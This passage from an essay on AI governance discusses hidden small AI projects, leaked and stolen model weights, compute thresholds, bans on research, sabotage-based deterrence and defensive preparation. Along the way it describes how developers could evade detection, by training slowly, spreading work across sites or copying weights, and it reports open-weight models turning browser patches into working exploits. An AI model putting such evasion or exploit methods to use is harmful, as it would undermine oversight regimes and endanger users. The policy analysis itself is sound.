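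A dangerous capability remains dangerous when somebody else has a better one. If a model can guide a beginner through making a deadly virus, the virus will be just as deadly even if a leading company has a model ten times as good. The company's lead helps only if its model can prevent the harm or repair it.

The lead may also stop mattering. Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, where further improvement makes no practical difference. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better digit reader has little extra value. If some kinds of attack have a similar ceiling, smaller projects will eventually reach it, and the leader will then have no advantage from being ahead.

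Copying can remove the delay. A thief who copied the weights of a leading company's newest model would have the same capability as the company on the same day, without building a data center or training anything. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. If each takes one byte, the model fits on a portable hard drive, and 16 H100s have just enough memory to run it. In 2023 Meta gave researchers restricted access to its first LLaMA model, and somebody posted the weights online within about a week. As AISI points out, nobody can withdraw weights once they are public, and users can remove the safeguards.

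A project with 16 chips can run only a few copies of a large model at once. That would rule out some dangers, such as a plan that needed millions of AI workers, but not all of them. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt by GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46 but did not complete the attack. Whether small projects could be dangerous therefore depends partly on the kind of catastrophe. Designing a pathogen or breaking into a power company might take a few copies of a good enough model, whereas outcompeting a large country's economy would take a great many chips.

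Hidden projects would also get closer to the frontier if governments paused development there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped without making other countries stop, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The competitors in these estimates needn't be secret, but the same reasoning applies to secret ones.

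How fast a hidden project caught up would depend on where its new methods came from. If a pause covered only large training runs, leading companies could keep finding better methods, and some would leak. If the pause covered research too, the hidden project would have to find its own. In Tadepalli's model, a project with 1% of a leading company's research compute progresses at 13% of the company's pace. At that rate, a hidden project that started from a downloaded model three months behind the frontier would need about two years to catch up. That is a useful delay, but much shorter than the decades some supporters of a pause have in mind.

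### Applying θ to AI

θ measured how much smallpox transmission was hidden. A rough equivalent for AI is the share of the danger that comes from projects nobody detects in time to stop.

Hidden projects' share of the total danger is a more useful quantity than their number or their share of the world's chips. Hidden projects with 3% of the world's chips might account for far less than 3% of the danger if they were years behind the frontier, or much more if one of them had stolen the best model in the world.

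The comparison fails on how much can safely go undetected. With an R0 of 6, perfect isolation could stop a smallpox outbreak even if almost a sixth of transmission escaped notice, and health workers who missed one patient could still find the next. AI projects don't infect each other, so there is no share of hidden activity below which the danger dies out by itself. A single missed project might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and finding it afterward would be little use.

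Suppose that n dangerous projects begin, that inspectors have a chance m of missing each one, and that a missed project has a chance p of causing a catastrophe. If the projects are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − m × p)ⁿ.

If there are ten projects, each with a 5% chance of being missed, and a missed project has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the overall chance of a catastrophe is about 5%. To lower that to 1%, inspectors could miss only one project in a hundred. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But India came close to eliminating smallpox while finding only 57% of outbreaks within two weeks, and no plausible inputs would make that detection rate acceptable for projects that could each cause a catastrophe.

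Deliberate hiding is a second problem. Families and governments concealed smallpox patients, but they couldn't change when the rash appeared or stop the disease from spreading to people who would report it. AI developers can change the signs themselves by training more slowly on fewer chips, spreading the work over many buildings or starting from a copied model. θ was roughly fixed for smallpox, but for AI it would probably rise as soon as governments began to enforce a limit. An estimate of θ based on today's companies, which mostly announce their data centers, would be far too low for developers who hide their work.

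### Lower thresholds and limits on research

MIRI's proposed agreement sets limits low enough to cover fairly small projects. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of an existing model. At the H100's usual rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 290 chips for 100 days, and a run of 10²² FLOP takes about three chips for the same time.

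Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting them too high could be disastrous. Some existing models already exceed these limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are open-weight models, so a ban on new training would leave many copies in circulation.

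The training limits depend on the agreement's ban on unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency improves threefold a year. After two years, the same capability would take a ninth as much compute, and the 16 chips could finish in under seven months. If these gains continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

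They would therefore restrict research as well, and not only because of steady progress. A single discovery can also produce a sudden jump, as the transformer did when it cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Somebody might also find a completely different way to build AI that needs few chips, and counting chips would then no longer work. The restrictions would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

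To enforce this, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research.

The main objection is that research leaves even fewer visible signs than a small data center. A researcher can have an idea anywhere and test an early version of it on a few chips. Interviews will also become less useful as AI models do more of the research, because a small team with a good model could do work that once took a large team. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and support it only because they see no other way to stop progress. They accept that governments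 might have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and abandoning the agreement.

### Deterrence between rivals

Governments could also try to deter each other without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a country that seems about to gain overwhelming power through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and go as far as bombing data centers. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

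The idea suits very large projects because a gigawatt data center is easy to find, impossible to move, and dependent on power lines and cooling equipment that are easy to damage. The threat of sabotage also makes up for imperfect detection. By the formula Parshall uses for inspections, a government that feared retaliation 19 times as much as it valued success would be deterred by a 5% chance of being caught.

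Rivals can't sabotage a project they haven't found, and threatening the visible ones gives every government a reason to build smaller, better hidden ones. A government that expected AI to give it permanent dominance might also value success so highly that no realistic threat would deter it. Rivals also can't see from outside how the owner uses a large data center, and bombing the wrong one could start a war.

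Terrorists and other small groups have no large data centers to threaten. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would instead keep advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models from them. That could work against a group that needed to buy thousands of chips, but not against one that needed only 16 chips and a model it could download.

### Defenses prepared in advance

If some small projects will go undetected, governments can try to make them less harmful. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time" for defenders. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading companies use this time to build defensive tools with their best models. Even if an attacker's model were nearly as good, a large company could run many more copies of its own model. Mythos Preview helped find 10,000 vulnerabilities, an early example of using a leading model for defense.

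However, finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. The developers of the web browser Firefox publish the code for some security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. The model was months behind the frontier, but an attack of this kind can work as long as it is ready before the victim's browser is updated.

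People can also be slow to install updates. In March 2017, Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Windows. A month later, hackers published a tool for exploiting it, which they had stolen from the US National Security Agency. That June, the NotPetya attack spread partly through the same flaw and caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide.

The main objection to relying on defense is that attackers have a lasting advantage in some fields. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a company whose excellent protein model might still not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. Scher and colleagues expect at least one new technology to be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. They add that attackers may be ahead for a time even where defenders would eventually win.

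The value of a few months' warning therefore depends heavily on the threat. Three to seven months is enough to fix many software flaws, but not to develop a vaccine against a new disease, test it and give it to most of the world. The first widely used Covid-19 vaccines were developed faster than any earlier vaccine, and they still took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorization.
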